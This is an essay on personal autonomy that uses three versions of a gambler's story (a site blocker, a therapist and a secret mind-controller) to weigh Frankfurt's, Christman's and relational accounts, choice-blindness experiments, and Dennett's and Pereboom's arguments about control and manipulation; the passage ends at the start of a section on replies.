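# Giving Up Control Without Losing Autonomy: Manipulation, Therapy and Delegation to Machines

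## Autonomy, control and delegation: the problem

Personal autonomy is governing one's choices and life by one's own values and reasons. The idea is important in ethics, medicine and law, where it explains why a doctor needs a patient's informed consent, and why it is disrespectful to overrule an adult for her own good even when she is about to make a mistake. Yet people routinely rely on habits, timers, doctors, advisers and computer programs, rather than their own conscious deliberation, to determine what they do and sometimes what they come to want. Mostly nobody thinks the worse of them for it. Under some conditions, though, this kind of reliance looks like a loss of autonomy, and philosophers disagree about which conditions those are.

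A woman gambles online and wants to stop. In the first version of her story (the blocker), she installs a program that blocks betting sites, so they do not load when she feels the urge to bet. In the second (the therapist), she sees a therapist, and after some months an advertisement for a betting site no longer triggers the excitement and excuses it used to. In the third (the secret controller), someone who can read and alter her thoughts secretly keeps her betting by weakening her resolve whenever it grows stronger. He is a controller, meaning an agent who steers another towards states that he wants and corrects course when needed.

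In all of these cases, the gambler at least partly lacks direct conscious control, meaning that something besides her attention and decision at the time shapes what she does. Yet most people would say that only the secret controller takes away her autonomy. Outside influence alone can't explain the difference, since everything anyone does is a response to circumstances they did not control, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Personal Autonomy* points out. According to the same entry, any account of autonomy has to explain what separates the influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers largely agree that brainwashing and addiction are the standard threats to autonomy, but disagree about why. The gambler is an instructive case because she starts out with something close to an addiction and, in one version, also undergoes something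 close to brainwashing.

Using the blocker and seeing the therapist are both forms of delegation, which means handing a task or decision to a person or thing while keeping the authority to set its purpose and take it back. She chooses what the program blocks and can remove it, though removing it must be hard enough that she won't do it whenever she is tempted. She tells the therapist what she wants to change and can stop going. Delegation of this kind looks like a way of governing oneself, because the decision to follow someone else's advice, or even their command, is still one's own judgement about how to act.

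### What autonomy requires

Most accounts of autonomy set two kinds of conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) calls competency and authenticity conditions. Competency covers the capacities for rational thought and self-control, along with freedom from debilitating pathologies and systematic self-deception. Authenticity means that the desires and values on which a person acts are in some sense her own, which many philosophers explain as her being able to reflect on them and endorse them. The gambler has trouble meeting both conditions, since she cannot reliably control her betting and disowns her desire to bet. But her trouble is limited to gambling, and she may run the rest of her life perfectly well, like the entry's example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous in general but may be helpless over one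 activity.

Some philosophers define autonomy as including independence from manipulation by others. The secret controller then destroys autonomy by definition, but this doesn't explain why manipulation undermines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a related point, that independence arguably has no fixed meaning until we know which kinds of independence autonomy requires. The three cases leave that question open.

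Freedom of action, the ability to act without constraint, differs from autonomy, which concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person to act. The blocker reduces the gambler's freedom of action, because at nine o'clock she wants to bet and cannot. The secret controller leaves that freedom intact, because she can bet when she wants to. Counting the options open to her would therefore make her seem more autonomous under the secret controller than with the blocker, when the reverse is true.

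### Hierarchical, historical and relational accounts

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gave the hierarchical account its classic form. His subject was freedom of the will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* make clear, but later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as place a bet or keep the rent money. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves a person to act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, a person acts autonomously when her second-order volition endorses the first-order desire behind the action. Before she gets help, the gambler is what Frankfurt called an unwilling addict, because she is moved by a desire that she wishes had no power.

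On this view, the blocker does surprisingly little for her. She installed it autonomously, since she endorsed the desire that led her to do so, but the program affects only her access to the websites. If she still tries to open them, her will is as divided as before, and the program has only reduced the consequences of that division. Therapy does more. *It's Easy Being Free* describes almost exactly this patient, an agent whose two levels of desire conflict and who could, with enough therapy, bring the lower into line with the higher. Frankfurt wrote that a person exercises free will in "securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions", a passage reproduced in course notes from Pomona College. He added that a person may feel the lack of this freedom if she knows that her will and her second-order volitions match only by luck. A patient who has worked at her therapy can claim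 that the match is partly her own doing.

On Frankfurt's view, the verdict on the secret controller depends on which of the gambler's attitudes he changes. Suppose he feeds her urge to bet but leaves her wish to stop alone. She is then still an unwilling addict and so not autonomous. But she would be just as unfree if the urge came from ordinary addiction, so the controller makes no difference to the verdict. Now suppose he also rewrites her higher-order attitudes, so that she is content to be a gambler. Her desires at both levels now agree, and a follower of Frankfurt has no grounds to object, because on Frankfurt's view only her identification with her desires matters, not their cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Problem of Manipulation and illustrates it with a hypnotist who interferes with someone's second-order desires. Frankfurt's view also raises the threat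 of a regress, since if first-order desires need endorsement from a higher level, that endorsement seems to need endorsement as well. Frankfurt replied that the series can end in a commitment that the agent makes without reservation. That may stop the regress, but a thorough controller could presumably implant such a commitment too.

Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, required that a person identify with the influences that motivate her and that this identification meet certain procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his later requirement that the process not become "in some way alien to the individual". This rules out the controller's influence. It is less clear whether it permits the therapist's, since the therapist also affects how the gambler sees her own desires, and calling the process "alien" comes close to restating the puzzle.

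John Christman's historical account tries to specify what "alien" leaves vague by looking at how a desire came about. His opening condition, as set out in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (2020), is that a person is autonomous relative to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her reflection must also be free of distorting influences. The therapy patient easily meets this condition because she watched the change happen and welcomed it. The condition hardly applies to the blocker, because the blocker creates no new desire and the gambler already wanted to stop. The gambler under the controller has never noticed the process, but she would surely have resisted if she had, so she fails the condition. If the controller has also removed her capacity to resist, she still fails, because her reflection is distorted.

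This is the verdict that most people want, and it depends on the controller's interference, but the historical account behind it has problems. It is often hard to know what a person would have done had she paid attention. She may also welcome a desire but hate how she got it, like a patient who is glad to have lost interest in betting but hated every session. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the account also has difficulty with someone who freely chooses to give up her autonomy. Some philosophers doubt that origins matter at all. *Autonomy and History* reports Mikhail Valdman's rival view that a person makes a desire autonomous only by deliberating about it and deciding that it is worth keeping and acting on. On that view, even an implanted desire could become the gambler's own, provided that the deliberation was hers. The article itself argues that both approaches are too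 demanding, because many autonomous desires lack proper origins, deliberate approval, or both.

Relational accounts look beyond the individual's psychology. They grew out of feminist criticism of the older theories, particularly out of cases in which women have absorbed the belief that husbands have authority over them and endorse it on reflection. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes two kinds. On causally relational accounts, relationships and surroundings help people to develop and exercise autonomy. On constitutively relational accounts, a person's social environment or standing is part of what her autonomy is. The causal version allows that the blocker and the therapist can support autonomy. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, mentions Joel Anderson's idea of social "scaffolding", which includes technology and the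 built environment as well as other people. A program that keeps working when the gambler's resolve fails is a fair example. On the constitutive version, being under the secret controller's power counts against a woman's autonomy even if he has left her perfectly content. The same reasoning casts doubt on the autonomy of people who knowingly place themselves under someone's command, though whether they keep it has long been disputed.

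The families overlap. *Disputing Autonomy*, for instance, classes Christman as a "procedural" hierarchical theorist. But the families attribute the gambler's loss of autonomy to different things: a conflict within her, how her desire arose, or the power someone else holds over her.

### Manipulation and moral responsibility

Manipulation is, provisionally, steering someone by trickery, by pressure or by bypassing her reason. The exact definition is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most existing theories into these three groups. It also distinguishes ordinary from global manipulation. In its example of ordinary manipulation, Irving has run out of good reasons to give Tonya and turns to charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging, or making her doubt her own judgement. A betting firm's account manager who flatters the gambler and exaggerates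 her chances of winning is also engaged in ordinary manipulation. Global manipulation programs or reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, typically by supernatural means, brain engineering or radical indoctrination.

The secret controller falls somewhere between ordinary and global manipulation. He uses the methods found in stories about brain control, but as long as he works only on her betting, he leaves most of her values unchanged. Conclusions about one kind of case therefore may not apply to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, few philosophers have explored how the two kinds of manipulation are connected.

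Care is also necessary because the global cases were devised for a different argument. In the debate about free will, the "manipulation argument" is roughly that a victim of global manipulation does not act freely, and that living in a deterministic universe is relevantly like being such a victim, so nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely. Much of this literature is about whether the victim is morally responsible, meaning whether she deserves praise or blame. Responsibility and autonomy are closely related, and people want to be autonomous partly because they want to be accountable for what they do. But Frankfurt held that a person can be morally responsible even if her will is not free, a claim that appears in Oxford University Press's discussion questions on his essay. The gambler who loses the rent money may have had no autonomy over her betting that night and still deserve blame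 for ignoring the blocker that a friend had recommended a month earlier. A judgement that a manipulated person is blameless is therefore only indirect evidence about her autonomy.

### Four conditions that might make the difference

The secret controller differs from the blocker in at least four ways, any of which might explain why only he seems to take away the gambler's autonomy. "Access" here means the ability to learn or change what is in someone's mind. "Opposed plans" are a controller's aims that conflict with the person's settled aims or values.

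| Condition | Blocker | Therapist | Secret controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second agent steers her | No: the program carries out her own instruction | Yes | Yes |
| Access to her mind | None | Partial: what she discloses, and responses that she helps to change | Extensive: he reads and alters her thoughts |
| Opposed plans | No | No | Yes: he wants her to bet and she wants to stop |
| No consent | Consent given | Consent given | Consent missing |

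If the usual verdict on therapy is right, a second agent can have some access to a person's mind without destroying her autonomy. We can conclude little else from the table, because the therapist and the secret controller differ in the extent of their access, the direction of their plans, and whether the person consents. Comparing the two cases cannot show which of these differences explains the loss of autonomy.

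These conditions can occur separately. A secret controller might use all his powers to make her stop betting, as she wishes, so that their plans agree but she has not consented. She might sign up for a coaching service knowing that a casino owns it and wants to win her back, in which case she has consented to someone whose plans oppose hers. A medicine might strengthen her urge to bet as a side effect, changing her mind from outside without a second agent. Her brother might nag her to come to the betting shop because he likes company there, and his plans would then oppose hers, but he has no special access to her thoughts.

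One dependence remains, because opposed plans require a second agent to hold them. If each condition is simply present or absent, twelve of the sixteen combinations are possible, and the gambler's three versions cover only three. Each condition therefore needs a test in which it changes while the others stay fixed. Even these tests could miss a condition that matters only in combination with another. For example, access to someone's mind may be ruinous if an opponent has it but harmless if a friend does.

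## Why autonomy does not require direct conscious control

People can be autonomous without direct conscious control over what they do. They lack such control over much of what they do well, and over nearly everything they believe and want, so requiring it would leave hardly anyone autonomous. This rules out a simpler explanation than the four conditions, namely that the secret controller is objectionable because the person being controlled lacks direct conscious control. That explanation would make the blocker and the therapist objectionable for the same reason.

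### Skilled action

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he may never touch the brakes or the wheel. Frankfurt holds that the driver still guides the car because he is ready and able to intervene. If he fell asleep, or if the steering failed, the car might follow the same path, but he would no longer be guiding it.

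As Carter summarises the theory behind the example, behaviour is purposive when its course is open to adjustments that would compensate for interfering forces. Purposive behaviour is an action only if the person guides it. The widening of a person's pupils as the light fades is purposive, but it is not an action because she does not guide it. The driver does guide the car, because any correction to its course would come from him. This does not require his conscious attention, since he may be thinking about lunch for most of the descent.

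Di Nucci argues that this view clashes with Frankfurt's more famous 1969 example, which was meant to show that a person can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise. In such examples, someone is ready to make the agent act if he wavers, but never has to. If such a person sat in the passenger seat with a second set of pedals, the driver's readiness to brake would be useless, because the passenger would override him. If guidance requires an effective power to intervene, the driver would no longer be guiding the car, although nothing about its descent would have changed. This may be a flaw in Frankfurt's theory or a fact about controllers who don't intervene. Either way, whether someone guides an action can depend on things he doesn't know about.

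People often leave work to their bodies and tools while keeping what the philosopher Andy Clark calls ecological control. *Soft selves and ecological control* (Clark, 2007) defines this as top-level control that hands over much of the power and responsibility instead of managing every detail. In walking, for example, the springiness of muscles and tendons does much of what the brain would otherwise have to do. Clark denies that a system organised like this is out of control.

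His later chapter *The Active Body* gives figures for how much energy this arrangement saves. Honda's humanoid robot Asimo walked by controlling its joint angles very precisely. The energy it needed to carry a unit of weight a unit of distance was about 3.2, compared with about 0.2 for a human being. "Passive-dynamic" walkers, some of them children's toys, have no motor or control system, but they walk down a gentle slope with a lifelike gait because of the way their legs hang. When engineers added a little power to such a body, the resulting robot needed only about 0.2. Another robot, called Toddler, learned to change speed, walk backwards and cross carpet or bricks by making small adjustments to the walking motion its body already tended to produce.

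These figures measure energy rather than autonomy, and a toy that waddles down a ramp does not govern anything. Toddler is a better model because its body produces most of the walking motion while a controller can change its direction. It shows that one can give up control over details and still control where one goes.

The same is true of tools. A carpenter attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer, which Clark, borrowing from Heidegger, calls "transparent equipment". People even use their surroundings as a partial substitute for memory. Clark describes an experiment by Ballard and colleagues in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. They kept glancing back at the original, apparently picking up only a block's colour or its position each time. They usually didn't notice when a program changed a block's colour while they were looking elsewhere.

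In these cases the person still chooses the aim and is aware enough of what is happening to correct it when it goes wrong. This is true of the gambler with the blocker. If the program started blocking her bank as well, she would notice and change the settings, though not as quickly as the driver could brake. But when a tool becomes so transparent that its user no longer attends to it, the user may also be slow to notice that another person has tampered with it, just as Ballard's participants missed the changing colours.

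### Two ways of controlling one's own mind

People walk and drive to carry out aims they already have, whereas the therapist changes what the gambler wants. That difference may not make direct conscious control more important in therapy. Hieronymi (2004) argues in *Controlling Attitudes* that nobody can believe or intend something at will, the way most people can raise a hand. People control their beliefs and intentions in two other ways.

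Hieronymi calls one kind of control "evaluative control". A person exercises it by answering a question for herself. Suppose she expects the drive to the airport to take forty-five minutes, then learns she must leave at rush hour. By reconsidering how long the drive will take, she changes her belief without any further step. Someone who decides to change her shoes, by contrast, still has to change them. Intentions work like beliefs, except that the question is what to do rather than what is true. Hieronymi adds that people can settle such questions implicitly, unreflectively or even unconsciously, so evaluative control need not involve a conscious decision.

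To see why this is not believing at will, suppose that your life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, but you think he is guilty and you are a terrible liar. You have an excellent reason to want to believe he is innocent, but that reason has no bearing on whether he did it. If it convinces you, you come to believe that it would be good to think him innocent, which is a different belief. Hieronymi calls a reason "constitutive" if it bears on whether the belief is true, and "extrinsic" if it shows only that the belief would be good to have. An extrinsic reason can lead you to act on your own mind, but it cannot serve as evidence for the belief.

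Acting on one's own mind in this way is managerial control. People exercise it over their beliefs much as they do over cars and coffee cups, by doing something that will have the effect they want. In one of Hieronymi's examples, you cannot sleep because you are worried about whether your friends got home through a storm, so you phone them. You call because you want to sleep, but you believe they are safe because they answered. Calling puts you in a position to judge the question as you normally would.

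Hieronymi has changed how she uses a third term, "manipulative control". In *Controlling Attitudes* it is another name for managerial control. According to *Mental Muscles and the Extended Will* (Vierkant 2014), she later reserved it for cases in which someone imprints an attitude on her own mind without giving herself anything to consider. If the gambler sticks a list of her losses to the fridge, she exercises managerial control, because the list gives her something to consider. If she took a pill that made her believe that every betting site was rigged and forget having taken it, she would be exercising manipulative control.

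Manipulative control need not involve manipulation by anyone else. *Recomposing the Will* (Hall, Johansson and de Léon, 2013) begins with a scene from a Philip K. Dick novel in which Rick Deckard sets a bedside "mood organ" at night so that he will wake up feeling industrious. His wife, Iran, has scheduled three hours of depression for herself and programmed the machine to reset her mood afterwards. Neither of them reasons their way into these moods, but both have chosen them, and Iran has also arranged for hers to end. It would be odd to say that she has lost her autonomy, which suggests that people can sometimes bypass their own reasoning and remain autonomous.

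Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, argues that people can be responsible for their beliefs even if they cannot choose them as they choose their actions. We can rightly ask people for their reasons for believing something, resenting someone or being grateful, she argues, although none of these attitudes is voluntary. Each expresses the person's own view of the world, which is what we judge when we praise or blame her. Shoemaker (2022), in *Empathic Control?*, reports that many philosophers now treat evaluative judgement as a second kind of control alongside choice. Kruse (2017), in *Why doxastic responsibility is not based on direct doxastic control*, denies that responsibility for beliefs rests on direct control of either kind.

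But being able to ask someone for her reasons for an attitude does not show that the attitude is her own. Hieronymi admits in a footnote that beliefs and intentions produced by hypnosis or phobias are "difficult terrain", and leaves them aside. Suppose the secret controller gives the gambler the conviction that tonight is her lucky night. We could ask her why she thinks so, and she would probably have an answer.

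### Karl, willpower and the therapist

Vierkant uses Hieronymi's distinction to argue that therapy and willpower are the same kind of control. His example is Karl, who as a boy loved kicking cats and boiling frogs. As an adult, Karl is a convinced Kantian who never harms anyone, but he still enjoys watching strangers suffer. For years he satisfies this desire with gory films and thinks this is harmless. Then he sees pictures of torture at Abu Ghraib on the news and is horrified to find that he enjoys those too. He sincerely tells himself that this is bad, but the pleasure does not go away. Karl concludes that he is not responsible for the feeling because he can do nothing about it.

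Suppose a cognitive therapist could remove Karl's pleasure. He can then do something about it, provided he could reasonably be expected to know of such therapies. Many people would still feel that he is less responsible than if he could will the pleasure away, because although he would have gone to the therapist himself, the therapist would have changed his mind. Vierkant thinks this feeling rests on a mistake about willpower, and he uses Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) to explain the mistake.

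On Holton's view, people keep a resolution by refusing to weigh their reasons again. Vierkant gives the example of a woman who drives to the pub, having resolved to stay under the legal limit for alcohol. As she approaches the limit, she starts to think of excuses, such as that home is not far and the roads will be quiet. Refusing to reconsider takes effort, and if she tires before the evening ends, she reopens the question and probably orders another drink. Holton rejects a rival view, on which a resolution is like a promise to oneself and adds one more reason to be weighed. On that view, she weighs the excuses against her other reasons, including her resolution, and acts on whichever she finds stronger, which does not obviously explain why she would struggle. Vierkant supports Holton's account with Roy Baumeister's research on "ego depletion", the idea that willpower tires like a muscle.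 That research is disputed, but the experience of struggling with temptation gives Holton's view some independent support.

Applied to Karl, the argument runs as follows:

1. If Karl could get rid of his pleasure by willpower, we would agree that he had enough control over it to be responsible for it.
2. Willpower works by blocking re-evaluation, and is not itself a way of evaluating anything.
3. Willpower is therefore managerial control, since it is something a person does in order to affect how her judgement operates.
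4. Going to a therapist is also something that Karl does in order to affect how his mind operates.
5. Willpower and therapy are therefore the same kind of control, and if one is enough for responsibility, so is the other.

The second step is the least secure. Holton says that people maintain a resolution by "rehearsal", repeating their reasons for it without reopening the question. Going over one's reasons looks much like evaluating them. Vierkant replies that nothing can be both an intentional action and an evaluation, because this would amount to believing at will. On his reading, rehearsal only keeps other thoughts out, though he concedes that Holton may not have meant this. Even if Vierkant is right about rehearsal, the woman in the pub is repeating her own reasons for not drinking, so she still has them in mind, unlike, for example, a sedated patient.

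The two methods also achieve different things. The woman still wants another drink and only has to keep her resolution until closing time, whereas Karl's therapist would remove a desire permanently. The argument shows that neither method is direct control, but, as Vierkant allows, they can still differ in other ways.

His conclusion is also about responsibility rather than autonomy. If Karl knows about the therapy and stays at home, he may be to blame for his feelings, but he is hardly governing them. If he goes because he judges that nobody should enjoy torture, he is governing them, though slowly and indirectly. Like someone walking or driving, he then sets the aim himself and leaves much of the work to something else.

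One objection to this comes from Richard Moran, who holds that people normally change an attitude by deliberating. He argues that an attitude changed by external manipulation never becomes fully their own, because it lacks the usual connections with the rest of what they think. On this view, Karl might leave therapy with feelings that are morally better but not really his.

Vierkant's reply is that willpower also works by interfering with evaluation, so if therapy alienates us from ourselves, willpower must do so too. Hardly anyone would accept that, so we should conclude that not all intentional control of one's attitudes is alienating. This is a good answer to the claim that every managed change is alien, but Moran could reply that the woman in the pub reached her resolution by deliberating and her willpower only protects it, whereas Karl's new feelings would be the therapist's product.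 Vierkant even grants that the therapy passively installs an attitude by brute force, which is more than he needed to concede. That description would make therapy a case of manipulative control by Hieronymi's later definition, but a cognitive therapist typically engages patients' judgement by asking them to examine their thoughts and test them against the evidence.

A better reply uses Moran's own idea that an attitude is alien if it is cut off from the rest of what a person thinks. By that standard, Karl's current pleasure is the alien attitude, because it conflicts with his principles and persists whatever he tells himself about it. If therapy left him disgusted by torture, he could explain why the disgust was appropriate, and it would fit with the rest of his moral outlook. How he acquired a feeling would matter less than whether it responds to his reasons afterwards. But someone under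 the control of a thorough enough secret controller could still meet this standard, as they could Frankfurt's.

Joseph Heath and Joel Anderson argued that the will extends into the environment because external props achieve the same result as willpower. Fabio Paglieri objects that a prop such as the blocker can replace willpower but never be a form of it. He distinguishes self-control, which is an end, from willpower, which is one means to it. Willpower takes effort and runs out, but people can train it, and they stay in control while they use it. Props have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Odysseus, tied to the mast, can withstand any amount of temptation without trying, but he cannot untie himself if the ship starts to sink, and practice would not help him.

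Vierkant answers that willpower has one part that ties another. When the woman in the pub blocks re-evaluation, she stops herself from responding to new reasons for drinking, much as Odysseus stops himself from responding to the sirens. Many cases fall in between, and it is hard to say where willpower stops and mental tricks begin. Someone trying not to eat a cake might lock the fridge, turn on the television, do some difficult algebra, or stare at the one part of the cake that looks like slime. Hall and colleagues go further and suggest that "will" and "character" are little more than labels for the occasions on which people succeed. People actually rely on a mix of lists, friends, rituals and expensive tennis club memberships.

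Paglieri's point about flexibility is harder to dismiss. Vierkant observes that if starving relatives arrive, you can ring the friend who has the key to the fridge, and that the doorbell will interrupt the television. He adds that distraction can be more adjustable than willpower, because you can choose music of exactly the right length. But knowing when a restraint will end is different from being able to drop it when circumstances change. On Holton's account, the woman in the pub can reconsider at once if something urgent comes up, whereas Odysseus has to wait for his crew. So Paglieri is right that the methods differ, but they differ in degree, and the difference does not follow the boundary between mind and world, since an obsession may be harder to escape than a locked fridge is to open. Whether binding oneself in advance is compatible with autonomy depends partly on how easily one can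 get free when there is a good reason to, which for the gambler means getting past the blocker.

### Choice blindness

A weaker requirement might be that a person look at the result of a change and consciously endorse it, even if she did not control the change herself. We could test this by asking the gambler whether she is happy with how she now feels about betting. Experiments on "choice blindness", people's failure to notice that what they got is not what they chose, suggest that her answer would be less informative than it seems.

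In the original experiment, published in 2005, Johansson and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. On some trials, he used a card trick, with a second card hidden behind the first, to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

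Hall and colleagues write that participants detected "less than 75 percent" of these swaps, which means that more than a quarter went unnoticed. The wording is oddly weak for such a striking result, and the figure may be a slip for a lower one. Participants who noticed nothing still gave reasons, and some of these were confabulated, meaning they were sincere but could not be true. One participant said "I liked the earrings" when the face originally chosen had none. When the experimenters revealed the trick, people were often surprised and sometimes refused to believe it.

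The effect also occurs with consumer products, not just faces. In a supermarket, participants chose between pairs of jams or teas, then sampled the one they had rejected, presented as the one they had chosen. They noticed fewer than half of the swaps, although the pairs included flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In a mock online shop, the researchers altered the price and memory of the music player each participant had picked, and participants noticed very few of the changes at the checkout.

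Critics replied that people would do better with moral questions, where they deliberate more and care more about the answer. To test this, the researchers gave participants a two-page survey and asked them to rate how far they agreed with each statement. Some received general moral principles, for example about whether an action that might harm the innocent is permissible. Others received statements about controversies then in the Swedish news, such as prostitution and the conflict between Israel and Hamas. Several of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When the participant turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the survey and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that an action was wrong now appeared to have agreed that it was acceptable. The experimenter then asked participants to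 read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers. Participants detected 50 percent of the reversals in the statements about current issues, and fewer in the general principles.

Hall and colleagues found very few differences between the reasons participants gave for choices they had made and for choices they had not. They suggest that confabulation could be the norm, and that we should not believe someone's account of her own reasons without an argument that it is true. The results do not require so strong a conclusion. People may describe whatever photograph they are holding in much the same way, whether or not they chose it, and still have had a genuine reason for the original choice. The experiments also altered the record of what people had chosen, not the choice itself, so some failures to notice the switch may be failures of memory. And participants detected half of the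 reversals on topical questions, so people clearly have some knowledge of their own opinions.

The results show that conscious endorsement is a weak safeguard against manipulation. A person can examine an outcome that someone else has substituted for the one she chose, accept it, and give reasons that feel like her own. Suppose the gambler sets a weekly limit of £20 on a betting firm's app, and the firm changes it to £80 and later asks her to confirm the £80 limit. She might well confirm it and explain why £80 is sensible. She might sound just as convincing after successful therapy when she explains why betting no longer appeals to her. So her endorsement cannot by itself distinguish delegation from manipulation.

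This is a bigger problem if autonomy depends only on whether a person endorses her desires than if it depends, as in Christman's account, on whether she would have resisted the process that produced them. Participants in the face experiment looked straight at the photograph and accepted it without knowing about the card trick. Their surprise when they learned of the trick suggests that knowing about the process may prompt objections that inspecting the result does not.

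Hall and colleagues recommend relying less on introspection and more on "computer-mediated extrospection", the use of sensors and computers to observe one's own behaviour. This is sensible advice for the gambler, whose bank statements are probably a better guide to her habits than her memory. But anyone who relies on an outside record has to trust whoever keeps it. In the face experiment, the photograph in participants' hands served as an outside record of which face they had chosen, but the experimenter had picked that photograph.

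## What a second agent in control adds

In the choice-blindness experiments, the experimenter chose which photograph the participant ended up holding. If the cards had slipped by accident, the participant would have held the same wrong photograph and probably given the same reasons for liking it. Whether the difference between a deliberate swap and an accident matters to autonomy depends on what a second agent adds to an ordinary cause.

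### Causing and controlling

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the presence of a second agent in control mattered a great deal. He held that people can govern themselves even if earlier events cause everything they do, because causing something is not the same as controlling it. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) illustrates the difference with ballistic trajectories and remote control. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but can't correct its path if the wind catches it after firing, whereas a drone pilot can see the drone drift and steer it back.

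Under Dennett's definition in *Elbow Room* (1984), A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states A wants B to be in. A controller must therefore want something, so rain that cancels a picnic doesn't control the picnickers. The controller only has to be able to produce states in B's normal range, so a driver can control a car without being able to make it fly. The definition doesn't mention feedback, but it is hard to see how anyone could satisfy it for long without some, since a driver has to notice that the car has left its lane to bring it back.

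Suppose a brain illness gives the gambler a strong urge to bet every evening. She installs the blocker, gives her bank card to her sister, and goes to the cinema on the worst nights. The urge is just as strong, but her precautions help because the illness doesn't change in response to them. If the chance that she will bet starts at 80 percent and each precaution halves it, the three together reduce it to 10 percent.

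The secret controller, by contrast, learns from each precaution she takes what to do next. When she installs the blocker, he reminds her of the betting shop on the corner, which takes cash. When her sister has the card, he stirs up an old grievance until she demands it back. When she goes to the cinema, he makes the film seem dull. So the chance stays near 80 percent however many precautions she takes.

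This doesn't always make a controller worse than an illness. An illness could produce an urge that no precaution would contain, and a clumsy controller might be easy to beat. Addiction also seems to adapt, since people who resist one excuse for drinking or betting soon think of another. But addicts come up with those excuses themselves, under the pressure of a craving, and nobody checks the results against a plan. What the gambler learns about her cravings this month will probably still be true next month.

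The writer Sam Harris, who denies that anyone has free will, remarked that "a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings." Dennett agrees, but adds that loving one's strings includes protecting them from people who would like to pull them. Dennett thinks a person's autonomy is threatened when someone else gains control of the causes of their actions, not merely because those actions have causes.

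### Professor Plum and the goddess Diana

Derk Pereboom poses the best-known challenge to this view. In *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* (2017), he accepts that people would still shape and control their actions in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. But he denies that they would deserve blame in what he calls the basic sense, which means deserving it just because they knowingly did wrong, whatever good the blame might do. His opponents, called compatibilists, hold that people can be free and responsible even in such a world.

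Pereboom's argument uses four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. The cases differ only in the origin of Plum's egoism. In all four, he satisfies the conditions that various compatibilists have thought sufficient for responsibility. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) sets out these conditions. Plum acts from his own character, and no irresistible desire forces him. His desire to kill agrees with his second-order desires, as Frankfurt required. He responds to reasons, so he would have spared White if his reasons had been different in certain ways. He can also grasp moral reasons and sometimes restrains himself because of them.

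1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain at any time by a radio-like technology. Just before he starts to think about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason in ways that are often, but not always, egoistic. They do not manipulate him directly.
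3. Nobody built Plum, but his home and community trained him so rigorously that he came to reason in the same often egoistic way.
4. Plum is an ordinary human being in a deterministic world, and he kills White for egoistic reasons.

The argument's first premise is that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. Its second is that no difference between one case and the next could explain why he would be responsible in the later case but not the earlier one. It follows that he is not responsible in Case 4, where he is in the same position as everyone else in a deterministic world. According to Pereboom, the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision.

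Alfred Mele's zygote argument, which dates from 2006, needs only one case. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the state of her deterministic universe and its laws so well that she can assemble a zygote, place it in a woman called Mary, and be sure that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up with a sound mind, judges that the act is the best thing to do, and does it. The argument runs:

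1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any human zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is morally responsible.

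If these arguments are right, Dennett's distinction makes no difference to desert, and being secretly controlled excuses the gambler no more than growing up in a family of gamblers would. The distinction might still matter to autonomy, because a person could lack the freedom that basic desert requires and yet run her life by her own values. But anyone who thinks it does matter has to explain why control by a second agent would affect autonomy and not desert.

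Pereboom tests whether the agent matters by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came together by chance and affects Plum in exactly the same way. He thinks Plum is still not responsible. This is a good test because it removes the agent and keeps the effect, but its result is clearer in some cases than in others. If the machine made Plum grossly selfish moments before his decision, most people would probably excuse him, as they might excuse a man with a brain tumour. If the machine had assembled Plum years earlier and left him with a selfish temperament, it is less obvious why he deserves more sympathy than other selfish men. The test shows at most that someone can have an excuse without having a manipulator, and a manipulator might still make things worse.

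### Replies that find a difference

Buckareff borrows Michael McKenna's names for the two kinds of reply. A "soft-line" reply is that a manipulated agent differs in a relevant way from an ordinarily determined one. A "hard-line" reply is that the two are alike, but that both are responsible.

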